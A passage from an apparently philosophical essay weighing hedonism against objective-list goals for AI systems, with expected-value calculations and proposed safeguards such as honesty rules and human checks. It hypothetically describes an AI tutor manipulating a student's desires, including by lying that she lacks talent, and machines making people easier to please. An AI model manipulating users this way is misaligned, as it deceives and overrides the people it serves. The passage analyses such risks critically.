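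Edelman and colleagues want AI to distinguish a change that someone would endorse after reflection from one that comes from pressure or manipulation. It is hard to decide when to ask whether the person endorses the change. If the tutor asks beforehand, the student may reject a change that she would later be glad of. If it asks afterwards, a persuasive tutor may have produced both the new desire and the endorsement.

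Asking her both before and after the change helps, as does telling her how it came about. If she gave up statistics because the tutor falsely told her she had no talent, she would probably withdraw her approval on learning this, but she would have no reason to withdraw it if she took the subject up because the tutor found her an interesting problem. The honesty rule that Kazeev and Phan propose would also forbid the lie. Neither safeguard is complete, since a tutor could discourage her just by truthfully remarking every week that many students find the course hard.

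An objective list has an advantage here, because if knowledge is on the list, the tutor can't meet the goal by making her stop wanting to know things. A goal of pleasure doesn't have this protection, because a machine can make people easier to please. Hibbard abandoned his scheme for this reason.

### Why a hedonist might accept the longer list

A hedonist doesn't have to make pleasure a machine's only goal. She may doubt the machine's measurements of pleasure, and she may also have some doubt about hedonism itself.

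First, an AI's forecasts of pleasure may be wrong. Suppose an AI forecasts 10 units of pleasure from a plan that keeps people's friendships going and 12 from an unfamiliar plan that replaces them with something more enjoyable. A hedonist thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the second forecast is 10 units too high. The second plan's expected value is then 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9 units, so she should prefer the plan that keeps the friendships. The more plans an AI compares, the more likely it is that error has inflated the highest forecast.

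She could therefore use friendship, knowledge and freedom as warning signs. If a plan would increase pleasure but destroy all three, the AI would have to stop and let people check the plan. This reverses the proposal to use measurements of pleasure to catch bad plans in an AI with a wider goal.

Doubt about hedonism itself gives her another reason. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that only pleasure is good, and 20 per cent sure that a future of pure pleasure would be worthless. A mixed future would contain 90 per cent as much pleasure, along with knowledge and friendship:

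| | If hedonism is true | If its critics are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure pleasure** | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| **Mixed future** | 90 | 90 | 90 |

She should choose the mixed future unless she is more than 90 per cent sure of hedonism. The calculation assumes that 90 units of value on one theory are worth as much as 90 on the other, and philosophers do not agree on how to make that comparison.

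The choice also depends on how much pleasure the mixed future gives up. If it contained only 1 per cent as much pleasure, its expected value would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 18.8, and she should choose pure pleasure. A tutor or chatbot with a mixed goal would probably give up little, since knowledge and friendship usually bring pleasure anyway. But if a machine that could fill the universe with hedonium devoted everything to human lives instead, a hedonist might lose nearly all the possible pleasure. Under Bostrom's compromise, which sets aside one galaxy for people, she would lose almost none.

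The same reasoning applies to critics of hedonism. Someone who is only 80 per cent sure that knowledge is good in itself shouldn't build a tutor that makes its students miserable to teach them a little more.
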